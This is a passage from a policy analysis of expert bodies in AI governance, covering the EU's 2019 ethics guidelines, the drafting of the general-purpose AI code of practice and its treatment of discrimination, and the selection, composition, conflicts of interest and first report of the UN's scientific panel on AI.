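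Bengio and colleagues also justify their focus by uncertainty, arguing that the evidence dilemma is worst "where scientific understanding is thinnest". But understanding can be thin because a technology is new or because nobody has funded the research. Systems that work badly in Hausa or Quechua may do harm that hardly anyone has measured. If uncertainty were the only criterion, that harm would deserve a chapter as much as loss of control does.

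## Legal and technical experts in the European Union's AI rules

Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the scope of the 2026 AI Safety Report and so left out discrimination and privacy. A year earlier, Bengio and other experts in the European Union had faced a similar choice. They were not strictly an assessment panel, because they were writing commitments for companies rather than summarising research. Much of their argument was about the wording of a law. An earlier group of experts in the EU had already lost a dispute about what should be compulsory.

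### The red lines of 2019

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethics guidelines. Its 52 members finished the guidelines in April 2019. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, 23 members came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and members from lobbying associations brought industry's share to half. The group had four ethics experts and no academic specialist in data protection.

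Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", things nobody should do with AI in Europe. After several workshops, they proposed red lines for research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Metzinger says that the industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. The final guidelines mention "concerns" and "tensions" for companies to weigh. In slides for an event at the European Parliament that March, Metzinger (2019) objected that sometimes no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

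Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave a similar account. She said the head of Digitaleurope, a technology trade association, had made sure the term was removed. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment.

But the dispute did not simply divide ethicists from companies. Bergmann worked for a company, and two academic ethicists, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group over a section on long-term risks such as conscious or superintelligent AI. The group reduced the section to a footnote. Metzinger still called the guidelines the best document on the subject anywhere.

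Metzinger's larger complaint was about "ethics washing", in which companies prolong a debate about ethics to delay binding rules. The group had suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time. But the AI Act of 2024 made versions of two red lines binding by banning social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Elected politicians drew these lines, as Metzinger had wanted.

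### Thirteen chairs and a thousand participants

The AI Act also covers general-purpose models. Companies that provide the most advanced ones must assess and reduce their "systemic risks". The Act describes these duties in general terms and leaves the details to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they are meeting their duties.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, chose 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code of practice for these models. They led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. About 1,000 people and organisations took part, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). They sent 427 submissions before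 drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

The two law professors among the chairs, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, both worked in the group on transparency and copyright. The other three groups wrote the chapter on safety. Their chairs came mostly from computer science and AI policy, and the AI Office supplied legal advice. All 13 chairs worked in Europe or North America. That is understandable for a European code, but people everywhere use the models it covers.

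Companies had their own workshop with the chairs in October 2024, before the first draft. In March 2025, with one round left, the chairs were planning additional workshops for civil society groups.

### How discrimination left the required list

The safety chapter lists the risks that every company with a highly advanced model has to assess. This list changed between drafts:

| Version | Risks on the required list | Risks to fundamental rights |
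|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Discrimination required |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; manipulation; loss of human oversight; large-scale illegal discrimination | Discrimination required, privacy on a second list that companies had to consider |
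| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; manipulation; loss of control | All on an optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Companies must draw on them when they list possible risks |

DLA Piper (2024), a law firm, summarised the first draft's list. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights organisation, complained that the chairs had put bias last, treated it narrowly, and left out privacy and sexually abusive images. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) added these subjects to the second list.

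The change that caused the protest came in March 2025, in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs explained that they had "sharpened" the list to cover only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They considered some of the removed risks serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act, or other laws such as the EU's data protection regulation, dealt with them better.

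In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil society groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, about the downgrading of fundamental rights and of protections for children. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which took part in three of the working groups, thought the draft had moved away from the spirit of the Act. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) makes the fullest case against the change.

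For each required risk, a company had to define levels of severity, including one it would consider unacceptable. For a risk on the optional list, it had to do this only if it selected the risk for further assessment. CDT pointed out that outside assessors would check only the risks the company had selected, so nobody was responsible for checking whether it had left any out.

### What the Act's definition allows

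Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products other companies build on the model.

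The definition names fundamental rights, but it also contains a condition that many risks to those rights may not meet. Suppose an old, small model and a new, advanced one both recommend job applicants with Turkish names 5 percentage points less often than equally qualified people with German names. The small model screens 20,000 applicants with Turkish names a year, so 1,000 of them lose a recommendation. The advanced model screens 2 million, so 100,000 lose one. The harm is a hundred times larger because the advanced model is in far more products, not because of its capabilities, so on the chairs' reading it is not a systemic risk. CDT would include it, because other companies are most likely to build on the most advanced models.

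On the wording alone, the chairs have the better argument. A risk can have a significant impact because of a model's reach, but it must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. Their reading also had a practical purpose. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the chairs said they had written the commitments for about 5 to 15 companies. They feared that the duties would spread to hundreds of models as computing power grew, and wanted the Commission to confine the duties to risks at the frontier.

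CDT's best reply comes from the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret a law. Recital 110 gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of the risks in question, and it would be strange for lawmakers to choose examples that could never qualify. CDT also cited research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but could be more prejudiced against it. If that holds for the newest models, this kind of discrimination grows with capability. One line of research does not prove that the discrimination is systemic, but it is a good reason to require companies to check for it.

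The chairs' other argument, that existing laws already cover these risks, is weaker. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished systems, not to the models inside them, and mainly to systems in high-risk uses. A chatbot that recommends holiday flats might treat customers differently because of their surnames, but it probably isn't a high-risk system. Recruitment software is high-risk, so its maker must manage the risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design. If the bias comes from a model rented from another company, the maker may be able to do little about it. The third draft did not require the model's provider to tell the maker what the provider had done to detect bias.

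The other laws have gaps too. The EU's law on online platforms requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to rights, and the law on digital markets doesn't require such assessments at all. Data protection law applies to many models, but regulators were still working out how.

CDT also argued that the code had become an international outlier, because the 2025 edition of the AI Safety Report covered privacy and the environment. That argument is somewhat weaker now that the 2026 edition has dropped both.

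### Whether companies can measure discrimination

Some risks are easier for a model's provider to measure than others, which may explain part of the difference in treatment. Engineers can count the software flaws a model finds. They can also test for bias, for example by giving a model the same 1,000 CVs twice with only the names changed and counting how often its recommendation changes. But whether a difference is illegal depends on who uses the model and why. Under EU law, an employer can sometimes justify a rule that puts one group at a disadvantage if the rule is necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. The model's provider usually won't know the employer's aim.

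The chairs had already considered this problem. In the second draft, they explained that they had chosen the required risks partly because companies could assess them at the model level and some already did. Illegal discrimination was then on the list, so they evidently thought it met this test. They also noted that in some cases a company might be able to assess a risk but not reduce it. When they removed discrimination three months later, they gave legal reasons and did not say that it had proved too hard to measure.

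Manipulation stayed on the required list although it is probably no easier to measure than discrimination. The third draft defined it as causing people to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made, with significant harm on a large scale. Nobody can observe the decision a person would otherwise have made, so the chairs set a very low standard of proof. As a guide, companies were to treat the risk as present unless they could rule out, beyond reasonable doubt, that a system built on the model would use banned manipulative techniques. For discrimination, a company had to do more only if it concluded that the risk was specific to advanced capabilities. This is a clear case of inductive risk, because the chairs accepted many false alarms to miss fewer cases of manipulation but were willing to miss more cases of discrimination.

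### What the final code requires

The final chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July, is a partial compromise. Every signatory has to assess the four required risks and list other risks that its model might create, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and sexual images made without consent. The company then judges which of the listed risks are systemic, and the definition's strict conditions still apply.

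The chairs also added a model's capacity to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of risk that companies should examine. If a model is involved in a serious breach of EU law protecting those rights, the company has to report it within 15 days of finding out. Civil society groups won a requirement that companies consider fundamental rights, but companies still decide whether to investigate further. A company could decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk, never test for it in depth, and first deal with it under the code when it has to report an incident.

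### A scientific panel that can raise an alarm

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to help the AI Office and national authorities enforce the rules. The Commission selects members for their up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI. They must be independent of AI companies, and the Commission must ensure a fair balance of genders and countries. In 2025 the Commission invited applications for 60 places, with renewable two-year terms.

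No places are reserved for lawyers or ethicists. Rights specialists are more likely to join the advisory forum, a separate body for companies, civil society groups and academics, where the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has a permanent seat. The EU has in effect put technical expertise in one body and most legal and ethical expertise in another.

Only the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model. The panel needs only reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Act presumes that a model belongs in that category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also add models trained with less computation, including after an alert. The AI Office can respond to an alert by demanding documents or testing the model, but it doesn't have to.

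This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty because the experts can raise concerns early, while accountable officials decide what to do. The panel can also send alerts about risks beyond the code's four required ones, so it could warn about discrimination. But experts chosen for technical knowledge are more likely to notice that a model can help with a cyberattack than that it breaks equality law in recruitment. The advisory forum might notice the legal problem, but it can't send an alert.

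### Documents that lawyers and engineers can share

Lawyers and engineers also have to work together on individual products. The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, where a company develops and tests an AI system under a national authority's supervision. Two studies from 2026 use the idea of the boundary object, discussed earlier with the biodiversity panel's diagram, to explain how the two professions might understand each other in a sandbox.

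The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer introduced the concept of boundary objects in 1989, in a study of a zoology museum in Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. The museum's biologists depended on amateur collectors, whose interests differed from theirs. Both groups used maps of California with the same outline. The amateurs' maps showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' maps showed ecological zones. The shared outline mattered because a boundary object has to stay recognisable as the same thing however each group uses it.

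The AI Act's definition of systemic risk was a boundary object. Engineers could emphasise advanced capabilities, rights groups could emphasise fundamental rights, and both could support the same law. Their disagreement became serious when somebody had to turn the definition into a list.

Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, apply the idea of boundary objects to sandboxes, treating the AI system and the legal requirements as such objects. Where their meaning is unsettled, people also need "boundary negotiating artifacts", the researcher Charlotte Lee's term for the drafts, tables and models that groups use to work out a meaning together.

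When the Act's requirement of human oversight applies to recruitment software, an engineer may think a button for overriding the software is enough, while a lawyer may want a person with the time and authority to disagree with it. In a sandbox, the company might propose a test in which recruiters review 200 rejections and the software records how many they reverse. The authority might then ask how long the recruiters had to review each one. The next version of the test plan would set a minimum time, and the report at the end of the sandbox would explain why, so that other authorities could use the same reasoning.

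Deckenbrunnen and colleagues conclude that some legal uncertainty is useful, though they don't want lawmakers to be vague on purpose. If a standards body had decided too early that one click per decision counts as oversight, nobody would have asked about time. They also recognise that companies usually have more money and technical knowledge than regulators, so an open question may be settled in the way that is easiest to carry out, at the expense of rights. Their study is conceptual and has no participants, so it offers no evidence from an actual sandbox. It discusses only two technical tools in detail, and they acknowledge that it is still unclear how well these ideas apply to regulation.

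An overlapping team tested a tool of this kind on people. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, describe software that helps users choose tests for an AI system, run them, and share the results on a common screen. They designed it in three rounds:

| Round | Who gave feedback | What the team learned |
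|---|---|---|
| A concept | 10 people at a technology conference | Only the technical people really understood it |
| A working demonstration | 40 people at an AI festival and 60 at a workshop with national authorities | It was still too technical, and some users could not tell which legal category their system belonged to |
| An improved version | 30 people in a conference session and 40 in individual conversations | Technical and non-technical users both liked it |

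After the second round the team added a form that helps users describe and classify their system, and checklists for systems that don't need technical tests. These changes suggest what a shared document needs if both lawyers and engineers are to use it. The meaning of a test result also depends on the setting. The team points out that 99% accuracy may be fine for a security camera but unacceptable for a car that has to detect pedestrians.

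Landa-Oregi and colleagues conclude that the main problem in sandboxes is a lack of shared understanding rather than a lack of information. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The team collected opinions about its own tool, mostly from people at technology events, and recorded them in its own notes. Confidentiality agreements prevented the team from publishing quotations. Nobody had used the tool in a working sandbox, which the team lists as the next step.

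Both studies also include little about the people on whom companies will use these systems. Landa-Oregi and colleagues built the tool for developers, technical experts and authorities. Nobody invited trade unions or equality bodies to try it, but they could probably understand what it displays, and might ask why the test of the recruitment software compared men with women but not older applicants with younger ones.

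## How the members of the UN's AI panel were chosen

The European Commission chooses the members of its scientific panel from applicants. At the United Nations, 193 governments first had to agree on who would choose the members, which took from January to August 2025.

The idea of a panel came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a global meeting on AI governance. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, governments took up both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement, but left the details for later.

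### Seven texts in six months

Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks, describes them in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies.

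Costa Rica and Spain led the talks. They began with the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), and each later text changed who would choose the experts or what governments could do:

| Text | Who chooses the experts | What governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee oversees open nominations | Take part in a global dialogue that may suggest topics |
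| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 | Elect 40 advisers, who contribute to the experts' work |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half of them nominated by governments | Meet twice a year as a "Plenary on AI" and give the panel input |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes 40 and the General Assembly appoints them | Nominate candidates, hear one update a year |
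| Third revision | The same | Nominate candidates, hear up to two updates a year |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same | Hear up to two updates a year |
| Final text, 26 August | The same | Nominate candidates, hear up to two updates a year |

The May draft came closest to what the developing countries wanted. Its plenary would have been a subsidiary of the General Assembly, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* by CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks. The June draft, twenty days later, dropped both the plenary and the appointment committee. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that the June text gave fewer details than the earlier ones.

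The June draft kept nominations by governments, the July draft removed them, and the August text restored them. The final text is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325. It requires the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to governments' candidates, but he need not choose any of them. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote.

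The rules on conflicts of interest became stricter over successive drafts. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests. The third revision made disclosure compulsory and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. The fourth replaced the nationality limit with a limit of two members from the same employer or institution. The final text has both limits.

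Oweke doesn't detail the developing countries' reasons, but one is probably that they have more to lose if the formal channel is closed. A government with no AI laboratory and few specialists depends on the panel more than the United States or China does, and has fewer informal ways to influence it. Richer countries could point to the figures that governments deleted from the climate panel's summary in Berlin in 2014. Both arguments are sound, and the negotiators mostly accepted the second.

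### A panel without a plenary

At the climate and biodiversity panels, governments meeting in plenary approve the summaries and write the rules, including those on conflicts of interest and how authors prepare reports. Under resolution 79/325, governments do neither for the AI panel. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting which the same resolution created, and no government can change the text.

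Oweke says that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to write and apply the rules of procedure themselves. This makes the panel quick. The UN's AI panel has to report every year, while the climate panel takes six or seven years over an assessment and the biodiversity panel about three. This arrangement also means that nobody outside the panel decided how it should handle its members' interests.

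Governments still have some influence, since they can nominate and appoint members and fund the panel. They may also change or end its mandate in 2027, when they review the Global Digital Compact. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, the members' terms run until 11 February 2029, so the panel could lose its mandate halfway through their terms.

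Three researchers linked to Oxford University had suggested a different balance while the talks were going on. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, wanted an advisory council of 40 member states, which the General Assembly would elect for three years. The council would approve a committee of 15 to 20 experts, and four working groups would report to that committee:

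- capabilities and risks
- impacts on the economy and society
- access to AI, including skills and training
- AI and the UN's development goals

The experts' draft would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change a passage. Any state could add a dissenting footnote. A coalition like the one in Berlin would have needed 27 of 40 votes to delete a figure, whereas under the climate panel's consensus rule it only had to keep objecting. One reason Morse and colleagues gave for departing from consensus was that a yearly report leaves no time for long disputes.

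Richer countries might not have liked this plan either, because the bloc of 134 makes up more than two-thirds of the UN. If the council's seats had mirrored the General Assembly's membership, the bloc would have held about 28 of the 40, one more than the two-thirds majority needed to rewrite a sentence over the experts' objections. Morse and colleagues also proposed seats for each region and a norm of including the leading AI countries, which would have reduced the bloc's share, but a large enough coalition could still have overruled the experts.

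### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each place. Guterres said that three UN bodies had independently reviewed the candidates, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The three bodies were the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

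The third of these is an odd choice for an independent reviewer because it now coordinates the panel's secretariat. Oweke says that governments did not want to give that office the secretariat and preferred a working group of many UN agencies. The UN says in its *FAQ*, however, that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings.

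Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026. He said the panel would let all states take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). On 12 February the General Assembly appointed the whole list by 117 votes to 2.

The United States voted against the panel. Its delegate said the US would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The first objection is weak, since the panel has no authority over anyone and no government can edit its reports. The second is stronger. The UN published its criteria, but its *FAQ* doesn't explain how the reviewers weighed expertise against geography or gender, or how many of the 40 members had government backing. The biodiversity panel, by contrast, promised to say which government had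 nominated each person.

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained from the vote on its members because of an expert Russia had nominated. Ukraine's delegate said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The only Russian on the list is Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names at once, so Ukraine could not reject only his.

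Most of the other speakers were friendlier. Mexico's delegate praised the "solid balance" of disciplines and regions. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Britain and the European Union stressed independence and scientific rigour. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack skills and computing power) as a "core issue", and Iran wanted it to listen to developing countries. These priorities still divided along the same lines as in the negotiations. On 3 March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

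### Passports, homes and professions

The resolution asks for balance by geography and gender, and on paper the panel has it. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists 19 women and 21 men with 37 nationalities. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, made the same count four days after the vote, then counted again by where the members live. The results differ a good deal when the UN's five regional groups are compared:

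| Regional group | Members by nationality | Members by residence |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and Others | 15 | 25 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 7 |
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 2 |

If seats were divided equally among the regional groups, as they are on the biodiversity panel's expert committee, each group would have eight. Africa has eight members by nationality, and the Western group has nearly twice that. The panel can have at most two members of any nationality, but the limit doesn't cover residence, and nine members live in the United States.

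Three entries in the residence column are uncertain because the UN's short biographies don't make clear where the people live. They are Ressa, who co-founded a Philippine news site and teaches at Columbia University; Bilal Mateen, a Pakistani physician; and Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde, who runs a company called CoastGIS. Kherroubi Garcia must have placed all three in Britain or the United States to reach his totals. If they all live in their home countries, Africa has four residents and the Western group has 22. His finding that more than half of the members live in Europe or North America would then hold by one person, and only if Russia counts as Europe.

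Nationality matters for the panel's legitimacy, because governments look for their own citizens on the list. It is also some indication of a member's experience. Kherroubi Garcia argues that Senegalese or Nigerian scientists who move abroad are still Senegalese or Nigerian scientists, and that a panel gains from people who know two societies. Rita Orji, a Nigerian professor in Canada, works on fair and responsible AI. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

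Where members live is a better guide than their nationality to what they see at work. A member living in Kampala notices when a health chatbot fails in Luganda or stops working in a power cut, and is easier for Ugandan officials to reach. One living in New Jersey has American colleagues and grants, and probably American research questions. Three members certainly live in Africa. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian in Kenya, leads a laboratory for Microsoft. Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, at Makerere University in Uganda, and Vukosi Marivate, at the University of Pretoria, are the only members who certainly work for African institutions.

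A researcher's local post can still depend on money from abroad. Three of the panel's members are research partners of Artificial Intelligence for Development, according to IDRC, the Canadian development research agency that runs the programme with Britain's foreign ministry. Northern funders influence which questions researchers in poorer countries get to study, though this is no criticism of the three members.

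Still, the panel has far more members from the Global South than the writing team of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which had one. At least nine of the UN panel's 40 members work in the Global South, and about 17 are citizens of Global South countries, counting China and Chile.

The panel is least balanced by discipline. Judging by the UN's biographies, about 31 of the 40 members work mainly in computer science, AI or related engineering. The other nine are a journalist, a philosopher, two physicists, a coastal scientist, a physician, an expert on children's rights, a specialist in AI governance and a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund who now builds language models. Kherroubi Garcia's count is similar, with one member each in philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine. He seems to have classified members by what they studied,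 since he lists English but not journalism.

None of the members' biographies mentions legal training. The one lawyer in Kherroubi Garcia's count is probably Neznamov, the AI governance specialist. If so, the only member with formal legal expertise is the one whose appointment caused Ukraine to abstain, which is awkward for a panel whose subjects include human rights.

The panel has more normative expertise than these labels suggest, because several of the computer scientists study fairness or the effects of AI on society. Hoda Heidari's post at Carnegie Mellon University is partly in societal computing, and Aleksandra Korolova's at Princeton is partly in public affairs. But that work doesn't replace training in law or ethics. The resolution made this imbalance likely by calling for "outstanding expertise in artificial intelligence and related fields". A specialist in social security law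 who read that phrase in the open call might well have concluded that they weren't eligible.

### Employers and donors

Four members work for American technology companies: Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce, who is also a professor at Stanford. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of industry influence with four such members, and notes that critics have accused some of these firms of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. At least six other members work for or have founded companies, among them Neznamov and Román Orús, co-founder of the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing.

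Such members are useful because they know how companies build and test the newest systems, and companies don't publish much about that. United Nations University (2025) advised scientific panels to draw on insights from the private sector while avoiding conflicts of interest, though this is hard to do. Morse and colleagues proposed keeping anyone who currently works for a company or a government off the expert committee, allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group, and consulting companies through a separate council. All four members could then have contributed, but none could have helped to write the main report. Four members out of 40 can't win a vote on their own, but in a group that prefers to agree, one persistent member can get a sentence softened.

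The UN relies on disclosure instead. Candidates had to declare financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their declarations up to date. However, the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the declarations, and it doesn't say who reads them or when a member should stay out of a discussion. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found no declarations from individual members when the panel's first report came out in July. They compared this with three other bodies:

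- The European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of its experts' declarations.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports.
- The climate panel keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

Even the least open of these three has someone to check the declarations. Tucker and colleagues want the UN to publish its panel members' declarations in full and to set up a standing committee with rules on when members must withdraw. They stress that they have no evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Virginia Dignum, one of Tucker's co-authors, served on the advisory body that first proposed the panel.

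The panel's funding raises a similar problem. The resolution provides no budget beyond support from existing UN resources, and it invites voluntary contributions on condition that the UN makes them public. The donors named in the July report are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind. Each of the three donor countries has a citizen on the panel. That is unremarkable with 37 nationalities represented, but readers might see it differently if they knew that one donor had paid for most of the work. Tucker and colleagues propose pooling all contributions so that no government's money pays for a particular report. Their criticism appeared in Tech Policy Press, which has received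 grants from the Omidyar Network and says so under the article.

In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported on 25 September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems it assesses. In response, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This weakens the UN's claim that disclosure keeps the panel impartial, because the public learned of the ties from a newspaper. However, a tie to a company's funder is looser than a salary from the company, and nothing in the acknowledgement shows that a member changed a finding to please anyone. Less than two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, still listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their four main complaints.

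The panel could publish its members' declarations at any time if all the members agreed. Otherwise the decision falls to the UN secretariat and to governments, whose next scheduled opportunity to act is the 2027 review. Any government that still wants a plenary could argue there that the climate panel's plenary adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and that the AI panel has no body that can do the same.

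## How the UN's AI panel wrote its first report

The 40 members of the UN's AI panel had no rules for writing their first report and no plenary to approve it. When they first met in March 2026, their deadline was already set, because governments would meet in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, with 39 pages of text and 386 references. The report is a fair test of how well a group of mostly computer scientists can combine technical knowledge with law, ethics and experience from poorer countries in three months.

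### Seven groups and a meeting in Madrid

Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, the co-chairs, described the process to the General Assembly on 19 June. Their remarks appear in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatically generated record that may contain errors. The members agreed on seven themes and formed a working group for each:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
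- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

Members ranked the groups and joined the one where they thought they could contribute most. In each group, a volunteer facilitator kept the work on schedule, circulated drafts and raised problems at a weekly meeting of the whole panel. Facilitators had no extra say over the text. Members agreed unanimously that anyone could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings.

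In April they met in Madrid for three days and discussed the report's structure and scope. They also set up a small editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. Its weekly meetings, which were also open, were for making urgent decisions about the text and ensuring that the groups didn't overlook any task. Most members had two or three meetings a week, and the panel held more than 60 online.

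Open drafts let a physician correct an engineer's paragraph about hospitals before the text is final. But letting members choose their groups doesn't fix a shortage of particular skills. Only about nine of the 40 members come from outside computing and engineering. If they had spread out evenly, each group of five or six would have had one or two of them, but the groups on the economy, rights, child safety and governance each needed several. The report doesn't list who worked in which group.

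Three people from United Nations University also supported the drafting and editing, and answered to the panel on content. Nine rapporteurs came from other UN bodies, two of them from the human rights office. Britain's delegate asked how panel members and others had divided the drafting, and whether the panel would publish its methodology. Ressa had already said that the supporting staff had clear and limited roles, and she later described the drafting as collective. Neither co-chair said whether the panel would publish its methodology.

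The process also seems to have lacked outside review. The AI panel's account of it mentions no outside reviewers, and Bengio said the panel might arrange to consult outside experts later. By comparison, the climate panel's last assessment received 200,000 comments, and biodiversity assessments go through two rounds of review.

A reviewer might have caught a mistake about jobs in the executive summary. In the section on the economy, the members write that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 did kinds of work that nobody had done in 1940. In the summary, they write that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, without naming a country. A minister who reads only the summary could easily think the figure applies to the whole world.

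### What governments asked for

Thirty-five delegations spoke at the June briefing. The United States, which had voted against the panel, was not among them. Some of the requests can be compared with what the panel published twelve days later:

| Delegation | Request or question | In the July report |
|---|---|---|
| Uruguay, for the Group of 77 and China | Concrete recommendations on access, finance and technology transfer | Options such as local infrastructure and a global fund, little on technology transfer |
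| India | Equal attention to AI's opportunities | A section on science, health, education and agriculture, and examples elsewhere |
| Latvia | How AI can serve neglected languages | Detailed coverage, with a world map |
| Bangladesh | Job losses in garments, freelancing and outsourcing | A warning that most research covers rich countries and formal work |
| United Arab Emirates | Inclusion of people with disabilities | Assistive technology in the summary, no section on disability |

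Governments disagreed about whether the panel should recommend anything. The Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries that had negotiated over the panel's design, wanted "concrete and actionable recommendations". India aligned itself with the bloc's statement but warned the panel against prescribing policy. China hoped for practical recommendations, while Switzerland thought drafting them was not the panel's job. Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it and make it hard to stick to the evidence.

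The members didn't entirely keep to this. They wrote that "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and that the most urgent change in governance is to regulate the design of persuasive systems as well as their output. They also called a UN-based platform a promising place for continuous talks between AI developers and governments. This may all be good advice, but evidence alone can't show that a change is needed or urgent. The members could have named a goal first, as the biodiversity panel did with the sustainable development goals, and then said which measures would serve it.

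Indonesia's delegate asked which unanswered scientific question matters most, especially for developing countries. Bengio's answer was how to make sure that AI systems follow instructions, which is the subject of his own research. He then spoke about cyberattacks that people without expertise could launch with AI. Ressa spoke about languages, agriculture and child safety. Many speakers from developing countries had asked mainly about computing power, skills and dependence on foreign companies. The report covers these at some length, so the co-chairs' answers are a poor guide to its balance, but Bengio's answers suggest which subjects he thinks of first.

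### The floor and the ceiling

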